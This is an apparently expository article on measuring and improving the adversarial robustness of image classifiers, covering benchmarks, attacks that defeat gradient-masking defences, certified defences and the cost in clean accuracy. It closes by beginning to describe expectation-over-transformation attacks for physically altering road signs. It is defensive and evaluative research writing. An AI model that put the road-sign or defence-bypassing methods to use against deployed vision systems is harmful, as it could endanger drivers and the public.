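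RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack, lists both a lower and an upper limit on robust accuracy for a small network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). The lower limit is its proved accuracy, 32.24%, and the upper limit is its accuracy under attack, 32.64%. The gap is only 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, on which the network withstood the attack but was not proved robust. This narrow gap comes with a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. The leaderboard's top model scores 73.71% under attack but has no proved accuracy listed, so we know only that its robust accuracy is no higher than 73.71%.

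A lower bound also depends on software that works correctly. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

### Running the test

The tester first sets the threat model: the norm, the budget, the test images and what the attacker knows, which should include how the defence works. Small differences in these settings matter when people compare scores. RobustBench marks seven entries that used a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

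Next comes AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. This removes one source of flattering results, since a tester who chooses the step size and number of steps may choose badly. The four attacks are:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with long steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step and resumes from the best picture so far. CE stands for cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss.
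- APGD-DLR, the same search with a different loss, the "difference of logits ratio".
- FAB, or "fast adaptive boundary", which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and moves the picture towards it. The picture fails if the change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It alters square patches at random positions, queries the model, and keeps an alteration if it brings the model closer to a mistake.

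A picture counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. In *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show the effect of combining attacks, using 50 pictures and the classifier from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Simple PGD left 58% of the pictures correctly classified. In a shortened version of AutoAttack, APGD-CE made the model misclassify 19 of the 46 pictures it had originally classified correctly, and APGD-DLR added one more, which left 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%.

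With all four attacks and the whole test set, the same model scores 59.53%. The fuller test gave a higher figure because an estimate from only 50 pictures is unreliable, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

The second loss in AutoAttack guards against gradient masking, in which a model resists attacks only because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Suppose a developer takes the classifier that gave a stop sign scores of 5, 2 and 1 and multiplies all its scores by 100. No label changes, so every adversarial example still works. But the probability of "stop" now differs from 1 by about e⁻³⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and all its slopes become zero as well, and FGSM and PGD have no direction in which to move. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

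DLR = −(score of true class − best score among the other classes) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the original scores this is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75, and for the multiplied scores it is −(500 − 200)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.75. The attacker still has a usable gradient. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated, had also hidden the gradient by producing very large scores.

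AutoAttack doesn't suit every defence, so the tester then designs an adaptive attack, which targets the specific defence being tested. If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the tester runs the real step when computing the label but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). If the defence makes random choices, the tester averages the gradient over many runs.

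Testers have recently overestimated the robustness of a defence that relies on randomness. Diffusion purification passes each picture through an image generator that adds noise and then removes it, to try to remove the perturbation too. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that the defence's apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs. Talluri proposes at least 50 random draws as a standard for such tests.

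The last step is to check whether the attacks are failing for technical reasons. Carlini and colleagues recommended several checks in their 2019 guide to evaluation. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy more than one with a single step, and a white-box attack should lower it at least as much as a transfer attack or one without gradients. Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square by setting every pixel value to 0.5. No classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, so a measured accuracy of 30% at that budget means the attack is broken.

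One RobustBench entry shows why the comparison with transfer attacks is useful. The model from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points* (2021) scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. When testers added perturbations computed on another model, the score fell to 64.20%. Some of these perturbations caused errors on images where AutoAttack had failed, even though AutoAttack had direct access to the model being tested.

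A model can pass all these checks and still have an inflated score. Talluri reports that a newer attack, designed for models in which one part of the loss dominates the rest, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Defences that failed a second examination

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The developers of these defences had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially under the developers' own threat models. Talluri counts all seven as broken.

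According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 near the bottom of the RobustBench table have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%.

MeanSparse (2024) is a recent and less dramatic case. It is an extra step that developers add to a classifier after adversarial training. When an internal feature differs only slightly from its average, the step replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. It also makes the response flat around the average, so the gradient there gives the attacker no information. Testers therefore attacked it again with both versions of APGD and BPDA:

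| Classifier | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 base model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 base model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 base model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent improvement disappeared and the score fell slightly below that of the unmodified model. The classifiers still had some defence from their underlying adversarial training, whereas the weaknesses of 2018 had left classifiers with none. But MeanSparse's 1.57-point gain, which would have set a new CIFAR-10 record, came from the limits of the standard test.

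Croce and colleagues try to reduce such errors by restricting which defences they accept. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation of its own before producing an output. They also invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found as the "best known" figure, which is the one to quote.

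### Where the scores stand

In April 2026, the best model on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255. An ordinary classifier on the same table has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Robust accuracy has improved, but slowly. Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% on the table, close to the 45.8% they measured themselves. The best score rose to 65.87% with a model from 2020 and to 71.07% with one from 2023.

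Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares robust models with ordinary ones and names the MeanSparse classifier as the strongest on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The 75.28% is the AutoAttack result from before the adapted attack. The leaderboard's 73.10% should replace it, which moves the model to second place. Some of Bunzel's figure captions conflict with his text. According to one, no robust model exceeds 64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but he reports an average of 87.49% for the 98 models in that category.

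For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255, half as large. The best model in Croce and colleagues' table has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy, while an ordinary network has 76.52% and 0%. Bunzel gives 62.12% for the top ImageNet model, but this is again MeanSparse under AutoAttack alone, and its best known robust accuracy is 58.92%. The table omits the large-scale training described in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), so other models may have scored higher than 59.68%.

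Small differences in rank mean little. Even with 10,000 pictures, a score near 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points if we treat the test set as a sample of similar pictures. That is more than the 0.61 points between the first two CIFAR-10 models. Croce and colleagues' sample command for ImageNet uses 5,000 pictures, so the 0.12 points between first and second place there would amount to six pictures.

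### Why the ceiling may be below 100%

The developers of the leading CIFAR-10 model also investigated how much further the score could rise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. The pictures came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss, which combined errors on clean and attacked pictures:

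L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same. In the full version of the formula, B and E also depend on how closely the artificial pictures resemble real ones.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model less than a third as large with the same amount of computation. It scored about one point higher. A larger training run then produced the 73.71% record.

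The paper also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the paper estimated as about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end AI chips. Its record model had needed more than 10²¹ operations.

The compute estimate is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but the 90% ceiling is a long extrapolation from one family of networks, one dataset and essentially one training method. A better method could have a lower E. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better network designs.

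They then tested whether people could do better. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 pictures, including the 632 it got wrong without any attack. Three people labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 pictures and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. On average, people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

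If people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This implies they got about 64% of the 2,629 difficult pictures right. GPT-4 got 44.12% of the difficult pictures right, or 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

Some attacked pictures no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

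This exposes a flaw in the formal definition of robust accuracy, which requires the original label for every permitted δ. If a change within the budget makes a horse look like something else, a classifier is marked wrong for giving the label a person would give. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid pictures, their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.

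The effect on people is much larger than the slight bias Veerabadran and colleagues measured. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and the perturbations targeted a model that had learned to ignore many of the faint patterns people don't use. To mislead such a model, an attack has to alter more of what people can see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed on robust networks also misled people more easily.

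The trial is nevertheless small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. They saw the attacked pictures first, which may have made some of the originals easier to recognise. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is also weak support, because the human figure depends on which pictures this model got wrong and on the untested assumption about the other 7,371. The finding that some attacked pictures are invalid is better supported than any exact percentage. It means that 100% is the wrong target for this test, but most of the model's errors still count as errors, since people could recognise the original class in 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures.

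### What a score leaves out

A robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255 is one point on a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and can only fall as ε grows, but a single score does not show how steeply. Two models with equal scores at 8/255 may differ widely at 4/255 or 16/255, so someone choosing between them needs results at several budgets.

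Changing the norm also changes the test. Any perturbation with an ℓ₂ size of at most 8/255 also stays within 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a result for ℓ∞ at that budget also applies to ℓ₂ perturbations up to about 0.031. The usual ℓ₂ test on CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 0.5, which is 16 times as large, so it needs its own measurement. The best model on that test scores 84.97%, but this doesn't show that it is more robust than the ℓ∞ leader, because the models were tested against different attacks.

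Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. As the earlier comparison of norms showed, stickers and paint are outside all these budgets. CIFAR-10 also has no road-sign class, since its ten classes are all animals and vehicles.

The score also depends on the data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used the same network design and 50 million synthetic images for each of two datasets whose images are the same size. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 70.69% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 42.66% on CIFAR-100, which has 100, according to RobustBench for the second figure. A developer who applies the method to road signs can't assume either number and has to run the test again on road-sign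 images.

Resistance to attack also doesn't guarantee resistance to bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier, which had a robust accuracy of zero, got 74.4% right, while three classifiers adversarially trained for the ℓ∞ norm got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training does improve accuracy when results are averaged over many kinds of image damage.

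## Making a classifier more robust, and what it costs

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. The developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it the right labels for the altered pictures. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, write the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

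Here θ is the model's weights, and E is the average over the training pictures x and their true labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before. The developer solves the outer minimum by looking for weights that keep even this worst-case loss small. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

### One step of adversarial training

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few rounds of PGD. In Gonçalves and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one training step runs as follows:

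1. Take 128 training pictures and their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run 10 rounds of PGD on each picture, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.
3. Run the altered pictures through the model and average the loss, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss for the weights, and move the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it.

The next batch gets a new attack, computed on the updated model, because training on perturbations borrowed from similar networks does not work well. Mądry and colleagues point out that a white-box PGD attacker still reliably finds adversarial examples for a model trained that way. Ten rounds of PGD need ten forward and backward passes before the one that updates the weights, so each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

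Suppose one pixel value in the weighted sum favours the correct class by m on average, so it adds |w| · m to the correct score. An attacker can take away |w| · ε. If m is smaller than ε, the value lowers the correct score overall under attack, and adversarial training tends to shrink its weight. The model therefore relies less on faint patterns that would have helped it on ordinary pictures, which is one source of the loss in clean accuracy.

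Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard network, in this way. It reached 85.04% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The same network with ordinary training scores about 93% on unaltered images.

The protection is limited by the strength of the attack in step 2. When Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that weakens some of the network's internal signals, accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, a longer version of the training attack, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Protection is also weaker against attacks that use a larger budget or a different norm than those used in training. Long training can cause "robust overfitting", in which the model continues to improve at resisting attacks on its training pictures but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

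### TRADES and extra data

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES (2019), a variant of adversarial training, to let the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from a simple sum:

robust error = error on unaltered pictures + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly until an attacker changes them. A model with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy has an error of 6.4% on unaltered pictures and a boundary error of 18.32%, which add up to 24.72%. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

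L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards the right label on the unaltered picture. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. The second term therefore penalises a change in the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right.

In the earlier stop-sign example, an attack lowered the probability of "stop" from 0.94 to 0.25. The first term of the TRADES loss is about 0.07 and the KL divergence is about 1.08. With β = 1, the total loss is about 1.15, and with β = 6 it is about 6.5, almost all of it from the second term. Raising β makes predictions more stable but reduces accuracy on clean images. TRADES lets developers adjust this tradeoff but not eliminate it, and the method still depends on the strength of the inner attack.

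More training pictures can improve both scores because they reduce overfitting. According to Bunzel, 26.5% of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 category used extra data. Synthetic pictures also help, as they did for the record models described earlier, but the gains shrink as more are added.

The extra training pictures need not belong to any of the model's classes. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, added unrelated pictures and trained the model to remain unsure about them even under attack. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training gave 90.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 70.4% against ℓ₂ perturbations of size 0.5. Their method, RATIO, gave 93.5% and 70.5% when they trained it with smaller perturbations, of size up to 0.25, on the labelled pictures.

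### Cleaning the picture first

Input purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before classification. The simplest purifiers blur the image or compress it as a JPEG file, and more elaborate ones use image generators. *Keep It Real* (2025) explains that the method should work regardless of the classifier's own defences, which is attractive to a deployer who can't retrain the model. It also describes the amount of computing the generators need as a major drawback.

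Purification seldom recovers the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to perturbations and found that they usually weaken a perturbation by smoothing it. An attacker who designs the perturbation to survive the purifier may still be able to fool the classifier with what remains.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence on web shop pages that an AI agent had to read, so the figures don't apply directly to image classifiers. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence. It fell to 8.3% when the attack took the compression into account, although with only 60 pages the 95% interval runs from 1.7% to 16.7%.

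Diffusion purifiers are harder to test. BPDA, the method for attacking through a step with no useful gradient, often treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds this a fair approximation for blurring and JPEG compression but a poor one for diffusion, which changes even clean pictures considerably. If an attack fails for this reason, the defence looks more robust than it is.

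*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one later estimate of 45.83%, lower than the original claims. Stronger tests require so much computation that *Divide and Conquer* (2025) used only 512 pictures, as earlier studies had. With that few pictures, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, enough to hide many claimed improvements.

### Detecting an attack and declining to answer

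A detector is meant to flag altered pictures so that the system can reject them or refer them to a person. An attacker who knows about the detector can get past both it and the classifier with the same method as before, by adding the detector's score to the loss being optimised. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017.

A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low. This works only if confidence falls on unfamiliar pictures. Augustin and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a model was more confident about a familiar picture than about an unrelated one. Guessing would score 50%, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored 94.2%. When an attacker could alter the unrelated pictures to raise the model's confidence, its score fell to 1.6%. Under the same attack, an adversarially trained model scored 57.4% and a model trained with RATIO scored 84.3%. A confidence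 threshold that works on ordinary photographs may therefore fail when someone attacks the classifier.

An attacker can exploit even a perfect detector by triggering the alarm every time, which *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) points out would prevent the system from ever answering. A hospital may be able to send those pictures to a radiologist, but a fully driverless car has no one to ask. If the car has to ignore every sign that looks suspicious, an attacker can make it ignore a sign by triggering the detector.

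### A certificate from random noise

The defences described so far offer no proof of robustness. Randomized smoothing can prove that a model's prediction stays the same within a certain distance of an image, even for a very large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest distance that the method can guarantee.

A base classifier f labels many copies of a picture x, each with random noise added to every pixel value. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would give most often over all possible noise.

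Suppose that f labels a share p of the noisy copies "stop", and that an attacker then adds a perturbation δ to x. The proof asks how far that share could fall if we know nothing about f except p:

1. Adding δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖₂ in one direction. Along that direction, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The most vulnerable f says "stop" for every copy below some point t on this line and gives another label above it, because the shift pushes copies straight across the dividing point. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other f with the same p would lose more.
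3. For the share below t to equal p, t must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation.
4. After the shift, the share labelled "stop" is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ). The answer stays "stop" as long as this is above one half.

One half is Φ(0), so the answer cannot change if

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. Step 2 also shows that R can't be larger without more information, because the most vulnerable f would change its answer just beyond that radius. When the runner-up class's probability is known to be at most q, the general formula is R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

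With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. After a perturbation of length 0.5, at least 91% of the noisy copies would still get the label "stop". The guaranteed share falls to 63% at length 1.0 and to one half at 1.16. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius only to about 1.55.

An ℓ₂ radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one brightness step (1/255). Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, gives a length of about 28 if it changes every colour value beneath it by half the full range.

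The probability p also has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely label and another 100,000 to find a safe lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. They first had to train the base classifier on noisy pictures, because one trained only on clean pictures would not necessarily recognise them. On 500 ImageNet pictures, they found:

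| ℓ₂ radius | Noise level σ | Correct and certified at this radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Giving an answer without a radius is much faster and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures because no label was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force more abstentions with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, because it leaves the leading label barely ahead.

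### Certificates against stickers

Patch certificates use a threat model closer to a sticker attack. The attacker can place one square anywhere in the image and change the pixels inside it in any way, but can't change anything outside it. The defender has to assume a maximum size for the square.

PatchCleanser makes copies of the picture, each with a different area masked, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives every copy the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it tests each copy whose label differs from the majority by adding every possible second mask, one at a time. If none of the second masks changes a copy's label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

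To certify a test picture, the tester checks that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. The guarantee follows because, wherever the attacker puts a patch, one of the masks, M, hides it. A copy covered by M and a second mask shows none of the patch, and the tester has already checked that the classifier labels all such copies correctly. If some other mask produces a wrong label, adding M restores the right one, so the program rejects the wrong label. If the majority label is wrong, the copy under M disagrees with it and passes the second round.

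On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified defences had reached only about 55% clean accuracy. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites 64.9% certified accuracy for a later method and claims 75.5% for its own, which uses a single round of masks.

The paper's proof of the 75.5% is incomplete. Its theorems show that a chosen number of masks, k, will cover the patch, but not that the program then returns the right label. When the masked copies disagree, the program looks for a label that appears exactly k times. The attacker may influence every copy in which the patch is still visible, and could make a wrong label appear k times too. Until someone rules this out, the figure is not an established certificate.

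Road signs are harder than ImageNet for PatchCleanser. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested it on 43 classes of German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. It certified only 1.7% of the pictures with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one, because its masks often hid the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. With the small network, a mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of pictures, while one over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit pictures were certified, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits.

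Saxena and colleagues then retrained both networks on masked signs. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, but with the defence on, the larger network's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. These results come from one training run per network and 2,000 pictures with digital patches. The method may need 666 classifications for each picture. The larger network scored 85.7% under actual patch attacks, but those attacks targeted the undefended classifier. The 60.0% is the safer figure because it covers any patch of the stated size.

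These certificates describe performance on a labelled test set of clean pictures. A car in use has no correct label to check against, and the sign in front of it may already have a sticker on it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that earlier masking defences cannot certify a patched picture if the patch has changed the classifier's prediction. Hiding the patch restores the original prediction, so the masked copies can't all agree with the unmasked picture. Their own defence uses up to four masks and reached 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide.

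A weaker guarantee is only that the system will raise a warning when a patch changes its answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared the proofs for such detectors with results from real attacks and found a smaller gap on ImageNet than on road signs. A warning does not settle what the system should do next.

### The price in clean accuracy

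Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply the missing comparison. It compares each of 186 robust models, in four categories, with several ordinary ("vanilla") models. The best-model comparison uses the most accurate ordinary model on a public leaderboard, whatever its design. The architecture-matched comparison uses an ordinary model of the same design or, where no score was available, a similar one.

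| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best model | Points below the same or a similar design | Points below the same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

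For a buyer who could choose any model, the gap to the best ordinary model is the more useful figure. The matched figures better show how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs and more training data. The averages also include old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track fell 5.85 points short of the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust CIFAR-100 models fell 21.21 points short.

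The matched comparison is imperfect because 94 of its 184 matches use a similar design instead of the same one, and the ordinary models may have been trained differently. Augustin and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they trained the same network with the same settings. Adversarial training with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 96.2% to 90.8% and gave 70.4% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.5. A budget of 0.25 reduced clean accuracy only to 94.0% and gave 65.0% accuracy against the same perturbations. The smaller budget therefore provided most of the protection with less than half the loss in clean accuracy.

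### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict between robustness and accuracy would remain even with perfect training. To see how this can happen, suppose each picture contains 100 faint cues and one plain cue, which is right 90% of the time and which the attacker can't change. Each faint cue leans towards the right class by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

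The average of the faint cues has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every faint cue by 0.6 changes that mean to −0.3, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the plain cue is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. More data won't help, because the attacker can reverse the same information that gives the highest accuracy without an attack.

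The conflict between accuracy and robustness in this example arises only because the plain cue is sometimes wrong. Human vision is some evidence that photographs contain better plain cues than current models use, since people recognise most ordinary pictures and most small perturbations don't fool them.

Pang and colleagues (2022) objected on different grounds in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, arguing that the conflict comes from how robust accuracy is defined. This explains part of the measured conflict, since the human trial described earlier found that some permitted perturbations changed what a picture showed.

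Bunzel's results show that the loss of accuracy can shrink. A hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier came within 4.27 points of the best CIFAR-10 model, the smallest gap in its track. Two robust models beat their matched ordinary models, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, though one of those ordinary models had only a similar design and the other used an older training recipe. The theory establishes that a trade-off is unavoidable for some kinds of data and some limits on how much an image can be altered, but nobody has shown that photographs require one as large as today's.

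### Choosing between two models

Suppose that a deployer has to choose between the CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy and an ordinary model with 99.5% clean accuracy. Assume that the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, as ordinary models nearly always do in these tests. For every 10,000 pictures, the expected errors are:

| Attacked pictures | Errors, robust model | Errors, ordinary model |
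|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 50 |
| 100 | 658 | 150 |
| 727 | 773 | 773 |
| 2,000 | 1,006 | 2,040 |

If a share a of the pictures is under attack, the robust model makes 640(1 − a) + 2,472a errors and the ordinary one makes 50(1 − a) + 10,000a. The totals are equal when a is about 7.3%, and below that the ordinary model makes fewer errors.

With the 73.10% robust accuracy from the stronger attack described earlier, the break-even point rises only to 7.5%. The choice of ordinary model matters much more. Compared with an ordinary model that has 94.78% clean accuracy, the robust model is more accurate overall once about 1.5% of pictures are attacked.

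Mistakes rarely cost the same, however. An attacker can choose the most harmful moment and the most harmful wrong label, while ordinary mistakes are spread over many harmless cases. If a mistake on an attacked picture costs k times as much as one on an ordinary picture, the break-even point satisfies

a / (1 − a) = (99.5 − 93.6) / (75.28 · k)

If a mistake caused by an attack does 10 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake (k = 10), the robust model is the better choice once about 0.8% of pictures are under attack. With k = 100, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. If attacks mostly cause trivial mistakes, the threshold is higher, at about 44% with k = 0.1.

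The calculation also assumes that every attacker has full access to the chosen model. An attacker who relies on transfer will do less damage. If the ordinary model kept 50% accuracy under such attacks and the robust one 90%, for example, the threshold at equal costs would be about 13%. Few deployers know what share of their pictures is under attack, but they can judge whether a plausible estimate falls far above or below the threshold. It applies only to changes of up to 8/255 in small photographs. To calculate one for stickers on road signs, a deployer would need both models' accuracy under that kind of attack.

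## Altering a road sign so that a classifier misreads it

The attacks described so far change the pixel values of an image the attacker already has. Someone who alters a real road sign can change only its surface, and an approaching car's camera records that surface from a different position in every frame. The same alteration has to work in all of these frames, whatever the background and lighting. A printer will also reproduce some of the chosen colours badly.

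A perturbation of 8 brightness steps seldom survives when the sign is photographed from a distance. A sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign 320 pixels wide at 5 metres is 80 pixels wide at 20 metres, and each pixel in the second picture blends about 16 from the first. If the perturbation shifted each of those 16 values up or down independently by 8 steps, the blend would typically shift by only 2, which camera noise can hide. Physical attacks therefore rely on larger and coarser changes, which are usually visible to people.

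### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method behind most later physical attacks, expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t stand for everything that happens between the attacker's design x′ and the picture that reaches the classifier, such as a rotation, a change of distance, a change of brightness and some camera noise. The attacker looks for the design that will

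maximise E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ], with E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Here y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, P is the probability the classifier gives it, d measures how different two pictures look, and E is the average over random choices of t. The formula compares the pictures after the transformation because the classifier receives only transformed pictures. In each round, the attacker draws several random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves the design along the average gradient. This is still projected gradient descent, but it maximizes a different quantity.

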